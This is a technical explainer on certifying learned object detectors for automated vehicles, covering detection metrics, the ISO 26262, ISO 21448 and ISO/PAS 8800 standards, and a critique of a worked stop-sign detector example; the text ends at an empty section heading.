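# Certifying Learned Object Detectors for Automated Vehicles Before Release

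## What it means to certify an object detector

An object detector is a program that finds and identifies objects in sensor data. In a vehicle, it uses camera images, and sometimes measurements from radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), to locate pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic signs. Nearly all detectors in current vehicles are neural networks. Developers adjust a network's millions of numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs on a large set of labelled images come close to the labels. They don't write rules for recognising a pedestrian. Driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking depend on detectors, as do automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated limits.

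If the detector misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may not brake. Manufacturers, authorities and buyers therefore want evidence that the detector is good enough before the vehicle goes on sale. This is usually called certification, but the term can mean at least four things, and a detector can have only some of them by itself. The value of each depends on how the detector works and fails.

### From camera frame to braking

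The network's early layers pass small filters across the frame's grid of pixels. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a texture, and later layers combine these responses over increasingly large areas. A final stage then computes a candidate box and a score for each class of object at thousands of positions in the frame. Most candidates score close to zero. In many designs, the software next deletes any box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class, so that one pedestrian does not yield several boxes, and drops everything below a confidence threshold chosen by the engineers. Each remaining detection has a box, a class label and a confidence score. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, starts from this three-part output. The score ranks the detections, but engineers can't assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance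 of being right without measuring how often such detections are correct.

The detector's list of objects is an intermediate product. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the vehicle fuses camera, lidar, radar and map data, detects and classifies objects, predicts how they will move, generates possible trajectories, and turns one of them into steering and braking commands. Between detection and prediction, a tracker matches the boxes in each new frame to objects from earlier frames, estimates the objects' speed, and can keep track of an object through a frame or two in which the detector missed it.

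Tracking makes some detector errors harmless but leaves others as dangerous as before. Ten misses scattered over a minute have almost no effect. At 20 frames per second, ten misses in a row last half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. Misses in successive frames are not independent. A person in a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses them once will probably miss them again. If misses were independent, a detector that missed one pedestrian in ten would miss all five frames in only one of every 100,000 five-frame runs.

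### The metrics, with a small example

Testers compare the boxes in the detector's list with boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real objects. The boxes rarely match exactly, so testers compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the total area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. If the error is 20 pixels, the overlap falls to 2,000, the total area grows to 6,000, and the IoU is 0.33. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the prediction with the 20-pixel error fails even though its box still covers half the pedestrian, while the one with the 10-pixel error passes.

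A true positive is a detection with the right label, an IoU above the threshold, and an object that no earlier detection has already claimed. Any other detection is a false positive, and a real object without a matching detection is a false negative. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on where the engineers set the confidence threshold, so testers rank the detections by confidence and recompute the two figures as they go down the list, a procedure that *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) describes. Here is an invented test set with five pedestrians, A to E, for which the detector outputs six boxes:

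| Confidence | What the box covers | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Pedestrian A | true positive | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | Pedestrian B | true positive | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | A letterbox | false positive | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | Pedestrian C | true positive | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | Pedestrian E, 20 pixels off | false positive | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | Pedestrian D | true positive | 0.67 | 0.8 |

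Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here recall rises in four steps of 0.2, at precisions of 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.67, so the average precision is 0.2 × 3.42 = 0.68. Benchmarks smooth the curve in different ways, which can shift the figure a little. If the same detector reaches 0.92 on vehicles, its mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 0.80. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) calls mAP the most common evaluation metric, and it is convenient for comparing two detectors.

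Mean average precision (mAP) is a poor safety measure. A vehicle runs at one confidence threshold, and at a threshold of 0.5 this detector misses pedestrian D entirely. Its recall for pedestrians is 0.6, which a reader could not infer from its mAP of 0.80. Pedestrian E counts as a miss and the box beside E as a false alarm, even though a planner might have braked for that box in time. mAP also gives the same weight to a child eight metres ahead and an adult eighty metres away on the pavement.

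The table has no column for true negatives, which are boxes that the detector rightly did not output. Hugging Face's *Object Detection Leaderboard* explains that testers leave these out because so many possible boxes match no object. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has room for about a trillion boxes with edges on whole pixels. A detector with a thousand false alarms in every frame would still judge about 99.9999999% of them correctly. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is therefore meaningless for detection, and so is a false-alarm rate per possible box. Testers have to count false alarms per frame, per hour or per kilometre instead.

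Other parts of the vehicle do not have this problem. Salako and Muhammad analyse a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Every call to the monitor has one right answer, so an assessor can fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix. In their made-up log of 50,000 calls, two are false alarms, two are misses and 49,996 are correct. An assessor can use such a log to estimate the probability of failure per decision. The estimate still takes some care, because nobody observes what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened, and analysts have to reconstruct that from recorded data.

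### Why ordinary software assurance fits poorly

Carmakers already have a method for deciding whether to trust software. They write down what it must do, break that into requirements for each part, review the code against the requirements, and test each part and then the whole. This works only if the requirements are precise enough to check and a reviewer can read the implementation.

The requirement "detect pedestrians" leaves open whether to count a person in a wheelchair, a child whose legs alone show under a parked van, a mannequin, or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Engineers can narrow it, for instance to upright people within 60 metres who are at least half visible, but each added condition excludes more cases. In practice, the training images and the annotators' instructions largely serve as the specification, and nobody can look through a million images to find what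 they omit. The requirement also becomes statistical, since no one expects a recall of exactly 1.

A reviewer can't check a neural network by reading its weights line by line. Branch coverage, a common measure of test quality, is also of little help. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines it as the percentage of a program's control-flow branches that a test executes. In ordinary code, an untested branch may hide a bug. But a neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a few images can bring coverage close to 100% and reveal almost nothing about how well the detector finds pedestrians. ISO also has a category for calibration data, which are parameter values that engineers apply after the software build, such as an engine's idle speed. Weights look somewhat like calibration data, but no one can explain why a particular weight has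 its value, as an engineer can for an idle speed.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an AI model is largely opaque and that neither inspection nor formal methods can settle whether it fulfils its safety requirements. Mathematicians can prove some narrow properties of a network, so this slightly overstates the limits of formal methods, but it is right for a requirement as broad as finding pedestrians. The paper recommends combining statistical tests with confidence intervals, tests on disturbed inputs, searches guided by the model's gradients, and test cases from domain experts.

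Showing statistically that a detector has a low miss rate takes many test pedestrians. If a tester presents *n* pedestrians, drawn independently from the conditions of use, and the detector finds every one, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a miss rate under one in 10,000 therefore takes some 30,000 pedestrians without a single miss. A thousand video frames of the same person do not count as a thousand pedestrians, because the frames are not independent.

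Engineers often deal with a component they cannot trust by adding a simpler one to monitor it. Skoglund and colleagues do this for a neural network that estimates the charge of a car battery. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature, and blocks the estimate when it could lead to overheating. They add that unless the monitor can intervene for every way the network can fail, the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements. That condition is much harder to meet for a detector, because no simple measurement like temperature reveals a missed pedestrian. A monitor that could recognise every miss would itself have to be a pedestrian detector.

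The statistical argument also needs a definition of "conditions of use". Engineers call these the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hands-off driving on divided highways with clear lane markings at moderate speeds. A narrow ODD makes the detector's task easier and the evidence easier to collect, but it also introduces a new way to fail. In the paper's example, the perception software determines whether the vehicle is inside the ODD, and if it is wrong, the driver may let go of the wheel on a road for which nobody tested the feature.

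### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

A detector can fail to report a pedestrian because a memory error has altered its weights, because of fog, or because someone has made a pattern that defeats it. In each case, the planner receives a list of objects that omits the pedestrian. Safety engineers nonetheless treat these causes as separate problems, each with its own standard.

ISO 26262, the 2018 standard on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions such as memory errors and programming mistakes, whether they come from random hardware failures or mistakes in design. Analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for people to avert the harm (C1 to C3). These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and higher levels bring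 stricter requirements on development and testing. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

A detector can fail in fog without having any fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers systems that cause harm although they are free of faults, and its introduction mentions that this applies particularly to machine learning. A functional insufficiency is a limitation of a system that works as built, and a triggering condition is the circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour. In its definitions, ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a highway.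 The insufficiency may also lie in the specification. If the specification omits an uncommon road sign, the system cannot process that sign properly, even if the engineers did everything else well.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Known hazardous scenarios are easier to handle. A team that knows its detector does badly in fog can test it in staged fog, then improve it or take fog out of the ODD. Developers can't list the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they drive or simulate for long enough to estimate the remaining risk. They then compare that estimate with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which they choose themselves because the standard doesn't specify one. The arithmetic from the pedestrian test applies here too, so supporting a claim of less than one hazardous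 event per million kilometres takes about three million kilometres without any such event.

A feature with a low rating under ISO 26262 can still require a risk assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show this with a hands-off driving feature. In their fault analysis, they rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible. When they analyzed the same feature for insufficiencies, they found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, for which ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. This is a worked example rather than field data, but someone could easily see "QM" on a perception component and wrongly conclude that it cannot hurt anybody. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components.

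ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not cover deliberate attacks. These fall under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Analysts using it describe threat scenarios and the attack paths that would realise them, then rate the risk by how feasible an attack is and how much damage it would do. Frequency of exposure, which is important in assessing faults, has no direct counterpart because an attacker chooses when to act. The standard covers a vehicle's electronic systems, including their components and interfaces, and it is not obvious how it applies to a sticker on a public road sign.

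All three standards may still change. ISO marked the vocabulary part of ISO 26262 for revision in July 2024 and did the same for ISO 21448 in October 2025. It is also reviewing ISO/SAE 21434.

### Four meanings of "certified"

A supplier who advertises a certified perception system usually means that an assessor has examined the product or its development process and found that it meets the objectives of a standard such as ISO 26262. The assessor may come from inside the company or from an independent body. A component can be assessed on its own, but the supplier of a detector may not know which car it will go into, how fast that car will drive or what other sensors it will carry. The supplier therefore has to assume some safety requirements, and ISO 26262 uses the term "ASIL capability" for a component that meets such assumed requirements at a given level. The carmaker has to check that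 the assumptions hold. The standards are voluntary, as the foreword of ISO/SAE 21434 states, but a law or a contract can make them binding.

Type-approval is a legal act in which an authority examines a type of product before sale and certifies that it satisfies the rules. The EU's definition covers a type of vehicle, system, component or separate technical unit (EUR-Lex, 2024), so components can be approved under EU law. For automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records as adopted in June 2026, provides for the approval of motor vehicles with regard to their automated driving systems (ADS), but a detector gets no approval of its own under it.

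In the United States, no authority approves vehicles or equipment in advance, and the road-safety agency NHTSA does not certify vehicles. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle or piece of equipment complies with the federal safety standards. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30115*, requires the manufacturer to fix a permanent label to each vehicle. It also forbids the manufacturer to certify if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certification is false or misleading. Self-certification covers only the applicable standards, so where no federal standard sets a requirement for detection, the label provides no evidence about the detector.

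A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an output stays within bounds for every input change in a defined set. It does not involve authorities or assessors. For a detector, it might guarantee that on one particular image, the pedestrian's label stays the same and the box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one, as long as no pixel changes by more than 1% of its range. The proof covers every change in the set, which no amount of testing can do. It applies only to the trained model, and it does not cover other images, or fog unless someone has expressed fog as a set of pixel changes.

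These four kinds of certificate establish different things, and none of them by itself shows that a vehicle will avoid pedestrians. Developers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the core of the UN's new approach to automated vehicles, in place of a single performance figure. The top claim concerns the vehicle, for example that within its ODD it hits pedestrians less often than a careful human driver would. That claim rests on claims about the parts, such as that the detector finds a pedestrian early enough for the vehicle to stop, that the tracker does not then lose the person, and that the brakes respond. Recall figures by distance and lighting would support the claim about the detector, and so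 might a robustness certificate or an assessor's report.

Each piece of evidence depends on assumptions that a critic can attack, such as that the test images resemble the roads in the ODD, or that the tested model is the one in the car. The second assumption can fail because developers retrain detectors often, and the old recall figures are not direct evidence about the new weights. In their example, Salako and Muhammad tie the failure count to one specific set of conditions: daytime driving on dry city streets, at a junction with traffic lights, at between 10 and 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software.

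## A stop-sign detector taken through ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard, and it applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals mainly with machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, so a team building an object detector has to work out much of the application itself. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives an example of how to do this, following a stop-sign detector from the hazard to the test result. Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors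 the ISO subcommittee behind the specification.

### What the specification requires

The process starts with safety requirements that vehicle engineers have assigned to the AI system. The developers refine these into requirements that they can check on a model. They then choose a type of model, specify and collect the data, train the model and test it. Testing includes verification, which compares the AI system with its own requirements, and validation, which checks that the vehicle engineers' requirements hold once the system is part of the vehicle. The developers also analyse the causes of the errors they find, and may return to an earlier step as a result. After release, they monitor the system in the field. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that a modified version needs a new approval before it goes into cars.

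Alongside this work, the developers build an assurance argument, which is the part of the safety case that concerns the AI system. The argument cites the documents produced at each step as evidence. A reader should be able to trace a requirement on the training images back to a requirement on the detector, and from there to a hazard. Skoglund and colleagues could leave ISO 21448 out of their battery example because a charge estimator has no complex sensors, but a camera-based detector needs it as well as the other two documents.

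ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how good the detector must be. ISO explains in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. The specification instead offers principles that each project uses to make its own safety argument. An assessor who finds that a detector conforms has therefore checked that its developers made and supported such an argument. The assessor has no official recall figure to compare the detector with, so two conforming detectors could differ widely in how many signs they miss.

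Hazard and risk analysis also lie outside the specification, which engineers at BMW and their partners consider a serious gap. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target figures for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends such a breakdown but is vague about the method. This matters less for a driver-assistance feature, because the driver catches most errors, but in an automated vehicle every later figure depends on the breakdown.

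### From missed signs to frames

In Hawkins's imagined vehicle, software resizes and cleans each camera image, and may reject one that is too dark or too noisy. The detector then outputs labeled boxes, which go into an object database along with information from other channels. A decision component uses the database to plan the vehicle's actions. The example covers only errors that the detector makes when it works as built, and Hawkins assumes that other engineers handle hardware faults.

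The derivation begins with the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The example contains neither number. Hawkins expects the number of acceptable misses to come from an analysis under ISO 26262. That is an odd source because, as Werling and colleagues observe, engineers following that standard are expected to fix every error they identify, whereas a perception system will always have some failures left. They give the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre. Engineers can always improve the system's performance, but intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate the requirement.

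BMW's framework gives a way to calculate the missing number. For short-lived situations that demand a reaction, Werling and colleagues multiply how often the situation arises by the probabilities that the system fails in it, that the failure causes a collision, and that the collision injures someone. The product is an injury rate, which they compare with the rate for human drivers. In their illustration, people driving manually suffer 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour.

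Suppose the developers allow missed stop signs to cause a tenth of that, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. Suppose also that the car meets three stop signs an hour, that one missed sign in 100 leads to a collision, and that one such collision in 200 severely injures somebody. The acceptable chance of missing any one sign is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ / (3 × 0.01 × 0.005), or 1 in 10,000. The inputs are illustrative, and a real team would argue over each, but the calculation has the right form.

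Hawkins then moves from signs to frames. The camera sees each sign many times as the car approaches, so the decision component does not need a detection in every frame. The system architect decides how many detections it needs, and the car's speed and braking performance determine how far away they must begin. From these considerations Hawkins obtains three safety requirements:

- SR1: the detector shall correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.
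- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the AI system shall place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Whether 80 metres is enough depends on the car's speed, which the example doesn't specify. A car at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared stops in 30 metres, which leaves 50 metres for finding the sign. At 50 mph the same braking takes 83 metres, so a detector that met SR1 perfectly would still find the sign too late for a comfortable stop.

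### Two detectors that both meet SR1

At 30 mph, a car covers the 80 metres in six seconds. With 10 frames a second, the camera takes about 60 pictures of each sign. SR1 allows the detector to miss 5% of them, but does not specify how the misses may be distributed. Two imaginary detectors show why this matters:

| | Detector A misses frames at random | Detector B never sees 1 sign in 20 |
|---|---|---|
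| Share of all frames with a correct detection | 95% | 95% |
| Frames missed per sign | about 3 of 60 | none for 19 signs, all 60 for the twentieth |
| Chance of missing a sign completely | 0.05⁶⁰, about 1 in 10⁷⁸ | 1 in 20 |

Both detectors have the same score under SR1, but in practice Detector A will never miss a sign entirely, while Detector B will let the car drive through five of every 100 stop signs, 500 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 derived above. Real detectors fall somewhere between the two. A faded sign is faded in all 60 frames, so there is no reason to expect them to be close to A.

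SR1's 95% could also be read as applying to each sign separately. B would then fail on the twentieth sign, but A would fail too, because it averages three misses in 60 frames and random variation produces four or more on about 35% of signs. No car would drive through a junction because of those misses, so this reading rejects a harmless detector, whereas applying the 95% over all frames passes a dangerous one.

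Counting consecutive misses works better. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after nine missed detections in a row, and according to a braking calculation, five more lead to a crash. The dangerous event is therefore a run of 14 misses. Detector A has about a 6 in 10¹⁹ chance of producing such a run starting at any given frame, while B produces one at every sign it cannot detect. To allow A's scattered misses but not B's blind spot, a comparable requirement for the stop sign might be that on all but one in 10,000 approaches, the detector reports the sign in at least ten frames before the car is within 40 metres.

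SR2 has a similar problem, and it is also ambiguous. Presumably Hawkins means that the detector should output none in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign. At 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate just under 1% would still give nearly 360 false stop signs an hour. Hawkins mentions that a detector may take trees and advertising boards for stop signs, and an advertising board stays in view for many frames, so false alarms are not independent either. Even if they were, and the decision component waited for three in a row, a false stop sign would get through about every 28 hours.

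The same confusion appears in the requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive for a different component, which determines whether the car is inside its ODD. They start from the general requirement that the system use diverse sensors to stay within the ODD, and derive nine numerical requirements from it. One requires at least 99% of classifications to be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires the component to compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If it also classifies at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99% figure allows 1,800 of them to be wrong. The two error limits in the first requirement therefore differ by a factor of 1,800, unless a long run of errors counts as one. Abbaspour and colleagues then propose measuring the resulting rate of hazardous events, comparing it with a target such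 as one per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements if the rate is too high. This comparison would expose an error of this size, and would also expose detector B.

### Three requirements in one score

Hawkins next turns the three safety requirements into a single performance requirement, MLR1, that developers can use in training and testing. Under MLR1, the mAP for stop signs shall be at least 0.90. Hawkins reasons that because mAP combines recall, precision and localisation, a suitable threshold can represent an acceptable trade-off between SR1, SR2 and SR3. But SR1 to SR3 are separate limits, so a low rate of false alarms does not make it acceptable to miss more signs.

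A detector can meet MLR1's threshold of 0.90 and still violate SR1. For example, a detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, but SR1 requires 95%.

The difficulty with SR2 is that precision depends on how common stop signs are in the test set. A detector might find 9,500 of the signs in 10,000 frames with a stop sign and raise false alarms in 1% of 10,000 frames without one. That is 100 false alarms, so its precision is 0.99. On a road where only one frame in 100 contains a stop sign, the same 9,500 correct detections would come with 9,900 false alarms, and precision would be 0.49. The same detector sits at the limits of SR1 and SR2 in both cases. Its mAP could be well above 0.90 on the first set and well below it on the second, depending on the confidence scores it gives the false alarms.

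SR3 is in metres, while mAP measures localisation by the overlap of boxes in the image (IoU). Hawkins recognises this and wants the developers to calculate distances from the images. The conversion is awkward because no single IoU threshold matches 1.2 metres both in depth and sideways, at all distances. A system with only a camera may judge the distance to a sign from its apparent size, so a box that is too large makes the sign seem too near. For a sign 80 metres away, an error of 1.2 metres corresponds to a box about 1.5% too wide and too high, and excluding larger errors requires an IoU of about 0.97. At 20 metres, 0.89 is enough. The usual threshold of 0.5 would accept a box that puts the 80-metre sign at 57 metres. For sideways errors, however, that threshold is stricter than SR3, because shifting the box by a third of its width, which is 25 centimetres for a sign 75 centimetres wide,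 already lowers the IoU to 0.5.

Hawkins proposes that developers show that any box that fails the IoU test also breaks the distance limit. This would prove that the test is not needlessly strict. For safety, however, they need to show the converse, that any box that breaks the distance limit fails the test.

In many vehicles, lidar or a map would supply the distance, and SR3 would then be a requirement on the combined system. Hawkins's wording suggests this, since SR3 applies to "the AI system" and the other two requirements apply to the machine-learning component. The specification does not require mAP, which Hawkins presents as one of many possible measures. The developers could instead set the confidence threshold that the car will use and report missed signs per approach, false stop signs per hour, and the distribution of position errors at that threshold.

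### 1,728 kinds of conditions

The second machine-learning requirement, MLR2, concerns robustness. The mAP of 0.90 has to hold over a range of conditions, which Hawkins calls a simplified list:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
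| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Such a table improves on "detect stop signs in all weather" because a critic can see what is missing from it. For example, the weather levels have no units, so two teams could disagree about whether a given fog is medium or high. The table also omits snow. Damage presumably means dents and fading, and a sticker designed to fool the detector, as in the attacks on production cars, has no level of its own.

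Like SR1, MLR2 can hide a weak spot. If "over the range" means an average over all conditions, a detector could do very badly in dark, foggy scenes and still pass. If it means every combination of conditions, the developers need enough images of each. The six rows give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 with the 43 classes of sign. The complete dataset has about 52,000 images, fewer than one per combination.

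This comparison overstates the shortfall somewhat. Hawkins's data requirement DR5 covers only "viable" combinations, and some are physically implausible, such as a dark scene with the sun at a glare angle. The team also merges some rare classes. If only a third of the combinations were viable and 30 classes remained, there would be 17,280 cells with about three images each, before the team removed any images. Three images are too few to establish 95% recall in a cell. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 59 independent signs with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Stop signs alone would require roughly 102,000 signs across all 1,728 combinations.

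The images also aren't independent. Hawkins doesn't name the dataset, but the description fits a well-known public benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) present in *Man vs. Computer*. It contains 51,840 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of video that they recorded in daytime in March, October and November 2010. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, so the dataset shows only 1,728 different signs, an average of 40 per class. The number of combinations in Hawkins's table is also 1,728, by coincidence.

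If this is the dataset, it fits the task poorly in other ways. Each image is a cut-out of one sign with a narrow margin, according to the benchmark's own page, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset*. That suits a classifier, which only has to name the sign. A detector also has to find the sign in a street scene, and a tester can't measure false alarms under SR2 without frames that contain no sign. *MTSD for Detection and Classification on a Global Scale* describes a more suitable collection. It has about the same number of fully annotated images, but they show street scenes from all over the world and cover 400 known classes of sign.

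### German signs and artificial rain

Hawkins sets five data requirements and checks the dataset against each. The images must represent what the vehicle's camera will see (DR1), and the signs must occur on UK roads (DR2). Annotators must draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part (DR3). Every sign in the UK regulations must have the same number of samples (DR4), and every viable combination of conditions must appear (DR5).

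The images come from Germany. To meet DR2, the team removes signs that don't apply in the UK, but this doesn't add the missing British signs that DR4 calls for. The change of country is fairly harmless for the stop sign itself, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. It matters more for speed limits, because Britain has 40 mph signs and the list of German speed signs that Paterson and colleagues later used (30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120) has no 40. Cars also drive on the left in Britain, so most signs stand to the left of the lane instead of to the right as in Germany. A detector trained on whole German frames may learn to expect them on the right.

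For DR1, Hawkins accepts a different camera because its performance is comparable and its images have the same resolution. But Hawkins's footnote to the requirement says the images should also reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle, and the check doesn't mention that. The assurance argument would look complete at this point because it has a requirement, a check and a record of the check. A reviewer would have to compare the check with the footnote to notice the omission.

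Too few images show heavy rain, so the team makes more. It uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then inspects a random sample of the results. Synthetic images are useful for training and may be the only way to obtain some combinations of conditions, but they are weaker as evidence. Streaks drawn over a dry scene may lack the drops on the windscreen and the reflections from wet asphalt that confuse real detectors, and the inspection only checks whether the rain looks right to a person. A hundred rainy versions of one sign also count statistically as one sign. To find out how well synthetic rain substitutes for real rain, the team would still have to collect some real rainy images and compare the detector's recall on both.

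### Choosing and verifying the model

The detector is a YOLO ("you only look once") model, a common design that predicts all boxes in one pass through the network. The developers start with weights from an autonomous truck's perception system and continue training on the new data, which takes less training than starting from scratch. Hawkins argues that driving scenes are similar enough that this doesn't compromise the requirements. That may be true, but DR1 to DR5 don't cover the images used to train the truck's weights, and a truck's camera probably sits much higher than a car's.

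The developers train a large number of candidates, test them on the internal test data, which is 20% of the images of each class, and keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2. From these they pick one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. Picking the best of many candidates on one test set favours those that scored well by chance, so the chosen model's score is likely to be too high. If the team divided the images at random, neighbouring frames of the same sign could also end up in both training and test data, and the test would partly measure how well the model remembers its training images. Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the images of a physical sign in the same subset. Hawkins doesn't mention such a rule.

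It therefore matters that the final verification uses separate data. Hawkins requires that people who took no part in development create the verification set. They include extra images from the extremes of each range and add combinations that experts consider hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Where they have no real images of a condition, they alter existing ones. This independence is valuable, but it is weaker if both teams use the same software to simulate fog and rain.

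Fog was the main worry for this vehicle's sensors. To test its effect, Hawkins uses DeepCert, a tool that increases a disturbance until the model fails, and reports that the chosen model, "Model 3b", keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. In *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which developed the original method for image classifiers, a haze level of 0.5 means that every pixel is an equal mixture of its original colour and a uniform haze colour. This could represent light or dense fog, depending on how far away the sign is, because contrast in real fog falls with distance. Fog that halves the contrast of a sign 80 metres away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, compared with about 90 metres if the sign is 20 metres away.

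The curve also may not describe a stop-sign detector. Paterson and colleagues named one of their classifiers 3B, and it distinguished seven German speed-limit signs in 32-by-32-pixel images. If Hawkins reused their result as an illustration, the vertical axis shows classification accuracy rather than mAP.

Hawkins's stated aim was to show that the detector is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but the haze result doesn't include a human score. Getting one would be fairly easy, at least for naming signs in still images. Stallkamp and colleagues had 32 people label the 12,630 images in their test set and found that the best neural networks outperformed them. A similar experiment with foggy street scenes would help relate the mAP threshold to what drivers can do.

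### How many signs a tester needs

Suppose the developers correct the requirement and set out to show that the detector misses fewer than one stop sign in 10,000. As with pedestrians, that takes about 30,000 independent signs without a miss, because a detector that misses exactly one in 10,000 has a chance of only 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 5%, of getting through them all. Each miss during the test raises the number:

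| Signs missed in the test | Independent signs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

At three stop signs an hour, 30,000 signs take 10,000 hours of driving. Driving past the same sign again helps only partly, because whatever makes it hard to see may still be there.

A good detector may also fail this test. A detector that misses one sign in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 signs without a miss. To have an 80% chance, it would have to miss no more than about one in 134,000. A developer who doesn't want to depend on luck therefore has to plan for a much better detector or a much longer test.

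The benchmark's test set falls far short of this. Its 12,630 images show only 421 physical signs, so even a perfect score would support a miss rate of no better than about 1 in 140, averaged over all classes. A detector that misses one sign in four could still get a perfect score on a class with about ten signs in the test set. A few hundred signs yield thousands of frames, but most of those frames give the tester no new information, so SR1 is harder to verify than the number of frames suggests.

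Werling and colleagues use a less demanding calculation. They treat all miss rates as equally likely before the test and take the average of the miss rate after it. With no failures in 1,000 encounters the estimate is 1 in 1,002, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 encounters instead of the 30,000 needed for the 95% bound. The estimate is a legitimate input to a calculation of average risk, but the true rate may well be higher, so a safety case should make clear whether it reports this estimate or the 95% bound. They also count whole encounters and define a failure as the sensor not detecting the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, which avoids the problem with SR1.

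### A single iteration

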